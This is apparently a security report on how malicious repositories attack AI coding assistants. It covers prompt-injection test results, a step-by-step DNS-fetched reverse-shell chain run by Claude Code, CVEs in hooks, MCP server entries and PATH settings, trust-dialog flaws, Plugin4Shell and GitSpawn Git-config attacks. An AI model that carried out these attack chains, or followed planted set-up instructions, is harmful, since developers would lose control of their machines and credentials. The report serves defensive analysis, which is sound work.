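| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Opus 5 resisted more than 99% of attempts, yet a persistent attacker got through in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had carried the same 0.56% chance of success, the expected number would have been about 27, so the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. Developers can therefore infer little from the average about any one situation, which may be nearly immune or quite easy to attack.

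Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test, since real attackers don't usually know the exact set-up they are attacking or get hundreds of tries without anyone noticing. But Shade was trained on older models, and an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. Anthropic warns more generally in the same card that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

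Anthropic's earlier results show the danger of comparing success rates across tests. VentureBeat reported that, according to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attacks succeeded in a constrained coding environment without added safeguards. A few months later, attacks on the newer Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of attempts. The test had probably become harder, since the newer model is unlikely to be so much worse.

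The Opus 5 card also compares vendors on a benchmark that mixes coding with other computer work. The benchmark's 1,130 attacks come from new scenarios that build on the public red-teaming competition of Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has published fewer results of this kind. According to VentureBeat, its GPT-5.5 card covered only known attacks on connectors, the links to outside services.

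### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

The best-known figure of 2026 comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs and published in August in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode is Claude Code's form of automatic approval, and Auto-review is the equivalent in Codex. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios with planted instructions, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one ten times per model on the versions of Claude Code and Codex current on 17 July.

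| Assistant and model | Permission mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Claude Code, average of the latest models | No permission checks | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

With permission checks off, fewer than one in a thousand attacks on the Claude models succeeded. That left auto mode almost nothing to stop, so the result is mainly evidence about the models and provides very little evidence about how good the classifier is. For Codex, the rates imply 137 successful attacks in Full Access and 42 in Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%.

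The true success rate could also be above zero, even with no successes in 720 runs. By a common rule of thumb, if no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the true rate is very likely below 3/n. That limit is about 4% if each of the 72 scenarios counts as one trial. Using all 720 runs would lower it to about 0.4%, but the ten runs of each scenario aren't independent of each other.

Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that it left out of the results, and this may have skewed the comparison between vendors. It would have worked against Claude if attacks carry over most easily within a model family, but in Claude's favour if Anthropic had meanwhile trained away the weaknesses of Opus 4.7. OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks, where both products used a connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the protections in each vendor's own browser extension.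 Anthropic adds that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change its score.

For a developer who clones a stranger's repository, the main gap in the evaluation is that none of the published rates covers text in a repository that leads to a command in the developer's shell. The attacks aimed at data theft, financial fraud and password phishing, and they reached the model through tool results and web pages. The Shade results are closer to the repository case, and the success rate there against the same model, Opus 5, was low but not zero.

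Two attacks from outside researchers fall in this gap. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a proof of concept in which text spread through a library's source code led to code execution when a developer asked the assistant to check that library for security problems. It worked on Claude Code in auto mode, including with Sonnet 5, and on Codex in Auto-review with GPT-5.5. In August 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, reported an attack by Rehberger on Opus 5 in auto mode, which Rehberger claims works 80% of the time. Neither Sonnet 5 nor Opus 5 had failed at all in the Trajectory Labs evaluation.

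## Mozilla's 2026 test: set-up instructions that led to an attacker's shell

Zhu and colleagues put their malicious code in a repository's build or test files, where a careful reader could find it. An attacker can also leave the code out of the repository and have a set-up script fetch it when it runs. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated this on Claude Code in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, published on 25 June 2026. They work with Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN), which runs a bug-bounty programme for flaws in generative AI. The developer in their demonstration asked Claude Code only to get a freshly cloned project running.

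1. The project's set-up notes listed two steps: install the required packages, then run an initialisation command once before using anything else.
2. Claude Code installed the packages and tried to use the program. The program stopped with an error message that gave the initialisation command as the remedy.
3. Claude Code ran that command.
4. The command started a shell script in the repository. The script looked up a text record in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses, and ran the record's contents as a command.
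5. Those contents opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's through which the attacker can type commands. It ran under the developer's account.

The developer's terminal showed two lines, one announcing that the platform was initialising and one that the environment was ready.

### Why each step looked ordinary

Many legitimate projects need a one-time set-up, and if someone skips it, a program that stops with a clear error is better designed than one that fails obscurely. Cloud tools routinely fetch their configuration over the network. DNS text records also have everyday uses, and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware* points out that email systems rely on them.

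It is a little surprising that the error message worked, because assistants refused to follow one in another test. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested nine pairings of assistant and model on poisoned set-up instructions. In one scenario, an error message recommended a package that was missing from both the README and the project's list of dependencies. All nine pairings refused to install it in all ten runs. The transcripts show that the models detected that the package was missing from those files and that the project already contained the module it was supposed to supply. Neither clue was available in 0DIN's repository, where the set-up notes and the error message gave the same command, which is easy to arrange for an attacker who writes both.

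### What a reviewer could have seen

Hall and Engelbrecht argue that the attack succeeds because nobody examines its parts together. A scanner that reads the repository finds a DNS lookup, network monitoring records one name lookup among thousands that day, and the assistant reads a set-up step in the project's own documentation.

The payload was stored only in the DNS record, so neither a reviewer nor the assistant could find it by reading the repository. The record held it in base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols, so a tool that searched for the typical wording of a reverse shell would not have matched it there either. The attacker could also replace the record at any time without changing the repository, so a reviewer who looked it up might find harmless text, and the next person to run the script might get the reverse shell.

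Hall and Engelbrecht go too far when they write that the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner would ever catch the attack. The script was in the repository, and one of its lines ran whatever text a stranger's DNS record held. An experienced reviewer would object to that line without knowing what the record contained, and a scanner could have a rule against it. Hall and Engelbrecht don't name any scanner they tried. Their repository would probably get past a quick look or a tool that searches for known malware, but someone who read the whole script would be more likely to notice the problem.

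### How much one demonstration proves

The post doesn't give the model, the version of Claude Code, the approval settings or the number of attempts. Hall and Engelbrecht write that nobody had to approve a suspicious command. Either Claude Code never asked for approval, or it asked about the initialisation command and the developer saw nothing wrong with it. The post therefore doesn't show whether Manual mode would have helped.

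The choice of model may have mattered a great deal. In the closest scenario that Bagmar and Saraf tested, the README listed a set-up command as mandatory, and that command quietly redirected the package installer to an attacker's server. Claude Code caught the attack in all ten runs with Opus 4.8 and all ten with Sonnet 4.6, but in none with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Copilot's command-line version never caught it with Sonnet 4.6. Codex caught it once in 30 runs across three OpenAI models. 0DIN's chain might therefore have failed against some of the assistants available that June.

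Hall and Engelbrecht hid no prompts and reported no victims. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* correctly calls their attack a proof of concept. Other accounts misread it. Harper wrote in *Mozilla Warns GitHub Repos Can Trick AI Tools Into Hacking Your PC* that Mozilla had discovered "widespread" malware on GitHub. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection*, an AI-generated entry in its monitor of AI harms, classifies the demonstration as an incident and attributes it to hidden prompts.

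Neither their post nor the coverage by Help Net Security, Tom's Hardware and SecurityWeek (*Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories*) includes a reply from Anthropic. The post also gives no CVE number or fixed version. Vendors may not regard such cases as vulnerabilities in their products. When AI Now Institute reported its own README attack to Anthropic and OpenAI, it noted that the attack fell outside both companies' disclosure policies.

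### Whether this is prompt injection

Hall and Engelbrecht call their attack indirect prompt injection, and it fits the broad definition. But nothing in the set-up notes was addressed to an assistant or conflicted with the developer's request. The developer wanted the project running, and Claude Code did what the documentation described as necessary. A person who followed the notes by hand would have run the same command, seen the same two lines and given the attacker the same shell. The attack looks at least as much like a Trojan horse, a program that hides a harmful function behind a useful one.

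Researchers disagree on whether poisoned set-up instructions count as prompt injection. Bagmar and Saraf treat them as a separate problem. They say indirect prompt injection works on a model's reasoning, while their attacks steer the ordinary action of installing a package. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, call such instructions injections but consider them qualitatively different from text hidden in a web page, because these agents are meant to follow READMEs.

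Planted set-up instructions are harder to detect than text that tries to override the user or doesn't belong in the document, because a legitimate README is also full of commands for its reader to run. Kao and colleagues tried 12 rule-based and 6 model-based defences on their planted instructions, and neither kind detected them reliably without too many false alarms. Bagmar and Saraf cite an experiment by Qu and colleagues in which openly malicious instructions never succeeded against strong defences, while the same payload inside documentation succeeded 11.6% to 33.5% of the time.

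### A developer with the same README

Attackers already use fake repositories against people. ThaiCERT's *Warning to Developers* (2025) describes a campaign that disguised malware on GitHub as investigation tools and GPT utilities. It is less clear how often developers would notice a planted set-up step. None of the 15 participants in the user study by Kao and colleagues detected the planted instructions, but the sample was small. Bagmar and Saraf did not compare assistants with people, and they present their argument about what assistants change as an account of the mechanism.

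That argument concerns the moment before a developer presses Enter. Developers usually glance at a command they have typed or pasted, and may notice a misspelled package or an unfamiliar address. This stops some attacks, though it is not a security measure. An assistant works through the installation, the failure and the repair faster than a person could, often without showing the developer each command before it runs.

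Errors also make people hesitate. A developer whose new tool fails on first use might search for the message online, check the project's bug reports, or lose interest and delete the folder. Claude Code treated the message as routine and ran the suggested command. Assistants are useful in set-up work because they keep going until the program starts, but that persistence also led Claude Code to take the step the attack depended on.

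The assistant was also capable of closer inspection than most people would do. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code installed a malicious package from an untrusted server in all ten runs. It identified the package as malicious all ten times, but only after the user asked for a quick security review of what it had just installed, when the code had already run.

Assistants resist some attacks better than people do. They corrected obvious misspellings of package names in almost every run, while an earlier study cited by Bagmar and Saraf counted 45,334 installations of misspelled packages in two weeks. Assistants were much worse at questioning where a package came from. 0DIN's attack exploited this weakness, because its command was spelled correctly but fetched content from a dangerous source.

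### Showing what a command will run

Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that assistants show what a set-up command will run, including the contents of any script it calls and anything that script fetches. They also recommend that developers treat set-up instructions and scripts in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code, whatever their assistant suggests.

Showing the developer the script would have been enough in this case. The path from the initialisation command to the script is short and entirely within the repository, so an assistant could follow it and show the developer the important line. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, includes tasks with the same omission, where the attack succeeds if the agent runs a README's script without reviewing its code. In some of these tasks the script itself steals the credentials, which reading it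 would reveal. In another the script downloads and runs a second script, so reading the first reveals only that a download will happen.

To show fetched content, the assistant has to fetch it before the script does. Inspecting content this way can catch an attack. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, Opus 4.8 in Claude Code refused a package from an untrusted server after downloading it without installing it, unpacking it and finding code that collected secrets. It caught that attack in all ten runs. The same model in Copilot's command-line version caught it in only 9 of 30 runs. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the lower rate to the lack of a pause before commands run.

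An assistant could look up a DNS record in the same way, but the attacker controls what each lookup returns. The record could hold harmless text when the assistant inspects it and a reverse shell a second later. Downloaded code could also fetch more code, and so on. No tool can work out in advance everything an arbitrary program will fetch, because that may depend on the date, the machine or the reply to an earlier request.

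A more dependable design would fetch the content once, show it to the developer and run only that copy. The harness would then have to intercept the script's network requests or rewrite the script, which is a bigger change than a more detailed approval prompt. Projects could help by recording a hash, a short fingerprint of the file they expect, so that the script stops if the content has changed. An attacker who owns the repository could record the hash of a malicious file, but they would have to settle on one file, which reviewers could inspect.

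It would be simpler for an assistant to warn that a script is about to run text from an outside server, which it can do without knowing what a record contains. Some legitimate projects would also trigger this warning. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined roughly 49,000 skills, which are packages of instructions that extend an assistant. It estimates that 910 of them, about 2%, have risky install instructions in their main document, a category that includes downloading a script and running it immediately. If ordinary repositories resemble skills in this respect, a warning on such instructions might be rare enough for developers to read it.

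Someone still has to interpret what the assistant shows correctly. In some of AI Now Institute's runs, Opus 4.8 detected that a compiled program didn't match the source code supplied with it, but ran the program anyway. A fixed rule is more consistent within the cases it covers. Bagmar and Saraf wrote a check that intercepts package installations and verifies names, sources and versions. It stopped ten of the eleven attacks they built it for, but it examines only the install command, so it would not have caught 0DIN's initialisation command.

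The second recommendation doesn't require anyone to predict what the script will fetch. A developer who treats set-up steps as untrusted code can run them where there is nothing worth stealing, or behind network limits that block the fetch. Tom's Hardware says few developers have such limits. Reading the scripts first uses up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save. A developer in a hurry could at least open the files that the set-up command calls and refuse to run any that execute text they have just downloaded.

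## Project settings that run commands once a folder is trusted

In 0DIN's demonstration, the attack depended on the model running the set-up command, which a more cautious model might have refused to do. Project settings can start programs without the model choosing to run them. When a developer starts Claude Code or Codex in a repository, the harness reads the settings files stored there, and some entries name programs for it to start.

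In several cases from 2025 and 2026, the folder-trust question failed to cover the risk from project settings that run commands. The commands ran before the developer answered the question, or after the developer agreed to a question that didn't mention them. Researchers also showed that commands could run months after the developer had trusted the folder, once somebody changed the settings.

### Hooks, server entries and environment settings

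Hooks are commands that an assistant runs at fixed points in its work, such as when a session starts or after it edits a file. A team might use one to reformat every file the assistant changes. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) explain in *Caught in the Hook* that hooks are attractive because they always run, whereas a model may not follow a written instruction.

An entry for a local MCP server contains the server's name and the command that starts it. The assistant runs that command when a session opens so that the server's tools are ready.

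Environment settings assign values to variables that other programs read. They can change what an ordinary command does without naming a command themselves. PATH, for example, lists the folders where the computer looks for programs, in order. Anyone who controls it can make a familiar command run their own program instead.

Teams keep these settings in the repository so that everyone who clones the project gets the same tools. Anyone who can get a change into the repository can therefore set commands that run for all its developers. Donenfeld and Vanunu point out that developers think of such files as metadata and rarely review them as strictly as code, so a malicious entry could go unnoticed in an otherwise useful pull request.

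### Claude Code: CVE-2025-59536 and two related flaws

Donenfeld and Vanunu work at Check Point Research, part of the security company Check Point. They reported three flaws in Claude Code between July and October 2025 and described them together in February 2026.

For the first, they wrote a hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session. The trust dialog said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". They chose "Yes, proceed" and expected a second prompt before the hook ran, since Claude Code required approval for ordinary shell commands, but the calculator opened immediately. Anthropic responded by strengthening the warning in the dialog, a change it completed on 26 August 2025. Hooks could still run once a developer accepted, but developers were more likely to know what they were agreeing to.

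The second flaw, CVE-2025-59536, was worse because the command ran before the developer answered the trust dialog. The improved dialog included a notice that commands in a project's MCP file might run, so Donenfeld and Vanunu looked for a way to avoid the dialog. They found two settings that approve MCP servers in advance, one for all of a project's servers and one for servers listed by name. Either setting could come from the repository, so an attacker could add a server and approve it in the same commit. When the researchers started Claude Code in such a project, the server's command ran at once, and the calculator appeared on top of the unanswered trust dialog. Since Anthropic's fix of 22 September, no MCP server can start before the developer approves it, whatever the repository's settings contain.

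The third flaw, CVE-2026-21852, involved an environment setting that holds the web address to which Claude Code sends its requests. Claude Code sent requests while the trust dialog was still open, and each one included the developer's API key, the secret that identifies the account to bill. An attacker who changed the address would have received the key. This wasn't remote code execution, because no code ran on the developer's machine, but Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that a stolen key gave access to files that a whole team had stored in a shared workspace. Since 28 December 2025, Claude Code has sent nothing until the developer accepts the trust dialog.

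ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* (2026) lists CVSS scores of 8.7 for each of the first two flaws and 5.3 for the third. Donenfeld and Vanunu do not say which versions contain the fixes, but they advise developers to run the latest release, since all the fixes came out before their article.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this group of flaws as a risk the company missed. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code running before the user had consented to anything. This happened because Claude Code read the project's settings during start-up and asked about trust afterwards. In each case, Anthropic delayed reading and acting on project settings until the user had accepted the trust prompt. The company recommends that anyone building a similar product treat opening a project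 like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the developer's disk.

Anthropic's main example is a hook that ran before the trust question, whereas Check Point's hook ran after the user chose "Yes, proceed". Anthropic doesn't say who sent the reports, so its example may not come from Check Point. Postponing the settings until the user trusts the folder stops a hook from running too early, but it doesn't protect a developer who says yes without knowing that a hook exists. That developer's only protection is the text of the trust dialog.

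### Codex: CVE-2025-61260

*CVE-2025-61260* (Mill and Vanunu, 2025) describes how a repository could make Codex run commands without asking the developer. Codex found its configuration folder through an environment variable, and a repository could include an environment file that pointed this variable at a folder inside the repository. When the developer ran `codex`, it loaded the attacker's configuration as if the developer had written it and immediately started every MCP server listed there. Mill and Vanunu used this to create a file, open the calculator and obtain a reverse shell.

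Codex also didn't check whether a server's command had changed since the last session. An attacker could contribute a harmless entry, wait for the maintainers to accept it, and replace the command later.

Check Point reported the flaw on 7 August 2025, and OpenAI fixed it thirteen days later in version 0.23.0, which stops a project's environment file from redirecting Codex to a configuration inside the project. Mill and Vanunu of Check Point tested that version and found the fix effective. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026), a copy of the official record, lists "v0.23.0 and before" as vulnerable, but given Check Point's test, it is probably wrong to include 0.23.0. The record appeared only in April 2026, so a company that relies on CVE records to schedule its updates would have learned of the flaw almost eight months after the fix.

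### After the yes, before the first prompt

By 2026 both assistants waited for the developer's answer before applying most project settings. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (3 August 2026) examined what could happen between that answer and the developer's first prompt.

Codex had by then added a second check for hooks. Since version 0.129.0, it has computed a hash of each hook's definition and skipped any hook whose definition is new or changed until the user reviews it. Hooks that an organization's administrators set centrally are exempt. The hash covers only the definition, so if a hook runs a script, someone can change the script without triggering another review.

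MCP servers had no such second check. When Datadog added a server entry to a project's Codex settings and trusted the folder, the server's program started immediately, without anyone using the server or sending a prompt.

Datadog used the PATH environment variable to make Claude Code run a program from the repository. Claude Code automatically calls Git at start-up to check the state of the project. Datadog changed PATH in the project's settings so that the computer looked first in a folder inside the repository, where Datadog had put a program named after Git. Claude Code ran that program, which then passed the call on to the real Git so the session looked normal. A vendor could block PATH, but Datadog points out that other variables have similar effects and that any program can define more of them, so no list of forbidden names would be complete.

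Attackers already exploit folder trust. Datadog cites the Contagious Interview campaign, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects. VS Code then ran a task from the project. A job applicant given a take-home exercise has a strong reason to trust the folder, since they can't do the exercise otherwise. In another case, three malicious packages from npm, the JavaScript package registry, installed hooks that Claude Code ran whenever someone reopened an affected project.

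The dialogs give such a developer little information to base a decision on. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) reports on TrustFall, in which the security company Adversa AI compared four command-line assistants and found that "Yes" was the default answer in all of them.

| Assistant | What the trust dialog told the developer about MCP servers |
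|---|---|
| Gemini CLI (Google) | The name of each server |
| Cursor's command-line version | A general mention of MCP |
| Copilot's command-line version | Nothing |
| Claude Code, from version 2.1 | No explicit warning. The dialog asks whether the developer created the project or trusts it. |

An earlier version of Claude Code's dialog warned that the project could execute code through MCP and offered a third option, to trust the folder but leave MCP off. Anthropic has since removed that option. The earlier wording matches Check Point's description of the dialog that Anthropic introduced in 2025 to fix the hook flaw. If they are the same dialog, Anthropic has withdrawn part of its fix.

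Removing the third answer also merged the decision to let the assistant read a stranger's code with the decision to let the stranger's programs start. A developer may want to allow only the reading. With just yes and no available, refusing usually leaves the assistant read-only or barely usable, so most people who want to get work done will say yes. Datadog advises developers to treat a yes as equivalent to running the project's set-up script, and to open unfamiliar repositories only in a disposable environment that holds no valuable credentials.

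### Settings that change after the developer has said yes

Even a careful developer deciding whether to trust a folder can check only the files in it at the time. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the AI security testing company Mindgard, describes an attack on developers whose decision to trust a folder was right when they made it. Mindgard found the same behaviour in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

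1. A developer opens a harmless project and trusts the folder.
2. Weeks or months later, someone changes the start command of an MCP server in the project's settings. This could be a new contributor, or an attacker who has stolen a colleague's access token.
3. The developer downloads the latest changes, as most do every day, and starts the assistant.
4. The assistant runs the new command without asking, because it remembers the folder as trusted.

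Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks something once and uses it later without detecting that it has changed. Mindgard found nine more ways to exploit the same flaw in Claude Code. Some ran commands, while others leaked data or planted instructions. In Codex, a later change to the project's settings can also affect the sandbox and the approval policy, much as Copilot could once switch off its own approval prompts.

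Mindgard proposes that the assistant store a hash of every settings file that can start a program, and of the scripts those files refer to. If a hash has changed the next time the assistant starts, it would show the developer what changed and who changed it, and wait for the developer to approve again. Codex already does part of this for hooks. According to Mindgard, Codex also computes a fingerprint of the project's configuration internally, but doesn't use it to revoke trust granted earlier. The proposal wouldn't protect someone who trusts a repository that is malicious from the start.

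One precedent is Cursor, which used to remember an approved MCP server by its name rather than its command. Check Point reported the flaw, CVE-2025-54136, and Cursor released a fix within thirteen days. Mindgard also cites VS Code, whose documentation describes asking for confirmation again whenever a server's configuration changes. However, current versions extend folder trust to the servers in the folder and by default restart changed ones automatically, which makes VS Code a weaker example.

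### Plugin4Shell

Storing a hash protects the developer only if the assistant checks the code it loads against that hash. Four assistants skipped this check for plugins, the add-ons that developers install from online marketplaces. *Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, describes the flaw.

A marketplace can pin a plugin to the version its reviewers checked by recording that version's commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one exact snapshot of the code. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned snapshot from Git, but none checked that they had received it. In the first three, someone who controlled the plugin's repository could create a branch with the hash as its name. Git then delivered that branch, and the assistant reported that it had successfully installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a different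 fault with the same result. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single line that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click". Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and that each update repeats the unchecked step. So when the marketplace pins a newer version, the malicious code can reach people who installed the plugin long before and have done nothing since.

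The attacker must control the plugin's repository, either by publishing a useful plugin and waiting or by taking over someone else's. AIR has evidence that both are feasible. An add-on it planted reached more than 26,000 assistants, and its research on takeovers covered 925 skills in active use. GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, so the version of the attack that affects Claude Code, Codex and Copilot works only for plugins stored elsewhere, such as on Bitbucket or a company's own Git server. AIR's claim of "millions of agents affected" refers to installations with the flaw, not to attacked machines. AIR also sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says neither was affected.

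AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told the vendors in June. Claude Code has included a fix since version 2.1.179, and Codex since 0.146.0. Microsoft had no fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its platform prevents such branch names, and the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. Google is retiring Gemini CLI and won't fix it.

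Red Hat's guidance on Claude Code plugins (2026) describes some that update without a fixed version or content hash, which an attacker would otherwise have to bypass. A user who reinstalls such a plugin gets whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment.

### Whose responsibility a hostile repository is

Vendors and researchers mostly agree on what the assistants did in these cases. They disagree on whether it counts as a vulnerability.

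The clearest clash was between Cursor and the security company Manifold. Cursor's command-line agent can work in a separate Git worktree to keep its edits away from the developer's own. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that, when a developer used this option, the agent read a set-up file from the repository and passed its contents to a shell. This happened before the agent asked whether the developer trusted the folder, and outside the sandbox even if the developer had explicitly turned it on.

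Manifold reported this on 20 July 2026. Three days later, Cursor released build 2026.07.23-e383d2b, which runs the set-up command only after the trust question. The company then closed the report as "informative", a label for reports without security impact, and published no advisory. Its reasons were that the user has to clone or open an attacker's repository and that Manifold hadn't demonstrated a way to bypass workspace trust.

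There is a good argument for the first reason. Developers routinely run other people's code, and a repository with a malicious test suite can take over a machine without any flaw in the assistant. If every such case counted as a vulnerability, there would be so many advisories that urgent ones would get lost among routine ones. Somebody has to judge whether a repository is safe to use, and the developer at least knows who sent it and why. A vendor can also improve a product without conceding that the old behaviour was a security flaw.

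Manifold replied that the product is meant for cloning repositories. The same precondition had applied to CVE-2025-64109, a 2025 Cursor flaw in which a file in the same project directory started an attacker's server on opening. That flaw received a CVE and a severity score of 8.8. Manifold argued that the command could do the same things in both cases, although a different file carried it. It added that people on older versions learn from an advisory that they need to update.

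Manifold's argument is more persuasive in this case. The trust question exists because some repositories are hostile. If opening a hostile repository disqualifies a report, no failure of the trust question could count as a vulnerability. Cursor's second reason is also hard to reconcile with its fix, which made the command run after the trust question; Manifold said it had previously run before. According to Manifold, the sandbox problem remained after the update.

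Mindgard's reports on changed settings are harder to judge, because the developer had already trusted the folder. All three vendors closed the reports. Anthropic said that trusting a workspace means trusting its contents as they change, with pull requests and code review as the safeguard. OpenAI added that repeated questions cause approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve, and that several tools might all ask about the same change. Google said the behaviour was intended.

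Mindgard answers that no dialog tells developers they are approving all future changes by any contributor. It doubts that reviewers would notice one altered word in a settings file among forty changed files. It also expects that asking for approval again after each change would add few prompts, because a project's server entries and hooks rarely change once they work. Mindgard gives no measurements, but OpenAI evidently found the extra prompts acceptable for hooks. A changed server command also starts a program, so it's hard to see why it should need less scrutiny than a changed hook.

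The Codex flaw, CVE-2025-61260, has a CVSS score of 9.8. The score breakdown reproduced in CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-61260* lists no user interaction, even though the developer has to run Codex inside the malicious repository, according to the flaw's description. Counting that as interaction would have lowered the score to 8.8 under the standard formula. The report on Cursor, by contrast, was dismissed because the developer had to open the repository.

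Another dispute over Cursor concerned its Windows version, which ran a program from the project folder if it had the same name as Git. Mindgard reported this in December 2025 and published it seven months later. The Hacker News' *Cursor Flaw Lets Malicious Cloned Repositories Trigger Windows Code Execution* (2026) found no patch, advisory or CVE by 15 July, although the newest version Mindgard had tested dated from April. Cursor pointed to Workspace Trust, its form of folder trust, but this defence is weakened because Cursor leaves the feature off by default.

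Anthropic also relied on folder trust in a dispute with the security company Wiz. Wiz disguised a link in a repository as a harmless settings file, but the link led to a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code's approval prompt showed only the harmless file's name. Anthropic called this "outside our threat model" because the developer had trusted the folder and approved the edit. Amazon, Cursor and Google treated the same pattern as a flaw and fixed it. Anthropic's argument is weaker here than in the Mindgard case, because the developer had approved a change to a different file. Claude Code now warns about such links, and Anthropic says it added the warning before Wiz's report.

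Vendors were just as divided when researchers showed that several assistants ran commands named in Git's settings. Heaton (2026), in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*, notes that OpenAI published three CVEs for Codex, while Hyrax records that an earlier report about the assistant Grok Build ended with the status "informative". A developer who watches only for CVEs and advisories will miss fixes like the one in Cursor's July build, as well as behaviour that a vendor considers intended.

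## Git settings and hooks that run code when an assistant inspects a repository

Git's settings, which are separate from the assistant's, can specify commands that Git runs during ordinary work. Coding assistants run Git constantly, sometimes before the developer has typed anything. In 2026, researchers showed that an attacker could use these settings in a repository to start a program in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and half a dozen other products.

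### Hooks and helper programs

Git's pre-commit hook is a script that runs just before Git records a set of changes, and teams use it to catch mistakes. Git looks for hooks in the repository's hidden `.git` folder unless the `core.hooksPath` setting specifies another folder.

The `.git` folder holds a configuration file for that repository. Some settings in this file take a command as their value. The best known is `core.fsmonitor`, which speeds up work in large repositories by having a helper program list the files that may have changed, so Git doesn't have to examine them all. Git runs the helper whenever someone asks for the repository's status or compares versions. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45033* reports at least 15 other settings that can name a command in a similar way.

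Git's developers consider these settings features. The security researcher Justin Steven recorded in a 2022 advisory, *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor*, that they had no plans to change them. The main protection is that cloning a repository creates a new `.git` folder on the developer's machine without copying the original's configuration file or hooks.

### GitSpawn

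On 1 September 2026, Francisco Rosales of Manifold published eight findings in seven command-line assistants under the name GitSpawn. The seven were Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, goose, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker prepared a repository whose configuration file named the attacker's program as the helper, and sent the developer the whole folder.
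2. The developer started an assistant in that folder.
3. The harness ran a status check in the background to find out which branch the project was on and which files had changed, since this information goes into the model's first prompt.
4. Git read the configuration file and ran the attacker's program under the developer's account.

The harness had started Git itself, so the program ran outside the sandbox and without an approval prompt. Heaton writes that in Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the program ran before the developer had accepted the trust prompt. In Qwen Code it ran before the developer had logged in, and in Grok Build it ran at the first keystroke.

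The attack works only if the repository arrives as copied files with its `.git` folder already inside, for example in a zip archive, on a shared drive or on a USB stick. Many headlines left out this limit. *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* (Blake, 2026) quotes Manifold as saying, "Cloning a hostile URL does nothing, and neither does fetch or pull." All of Manifold's demonstrations used a zip archive, according to *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026).

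This rules out most of the repositories that developers get from strangers on GitHub, but people also hand projects over as folders. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) points out that web agencies usually inherit old client sites as folders, because the client never had a repository address to give them. A client's folder is less safe here than a stranger's GitHub repository, even though it looks more trustworthy.

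### Cursor's CVE-2026-26268: a hook that survives cloning

The Digital Matters headline claim that "Cloning a Repo Is Safe" is true of GitSpawn but not of Git attacks in general. Git refuses to store a `.git` folder inside another repository, but it accepts a bare repository, which contains the same data and configuration without a working copy of the project's files. Git treats a bare repository inside a project as a folder of ordinary files, so every clone includes it. If someone later runs Git inside that folder, Git recognises it as a repository and applies its settings and hooks.

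Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks* describes an attack on Cursor by the security company Novee, which used a project with a malicious pre-commit hook in a nested bare repository. VPN Central's *Cursor AI coding agent flaw lets malicious repositories run code* notes that the developer might only clone the project and ask for an explanation of the code. The assistant then ran a routine Git operation in the nested repository, which triggered the hook.

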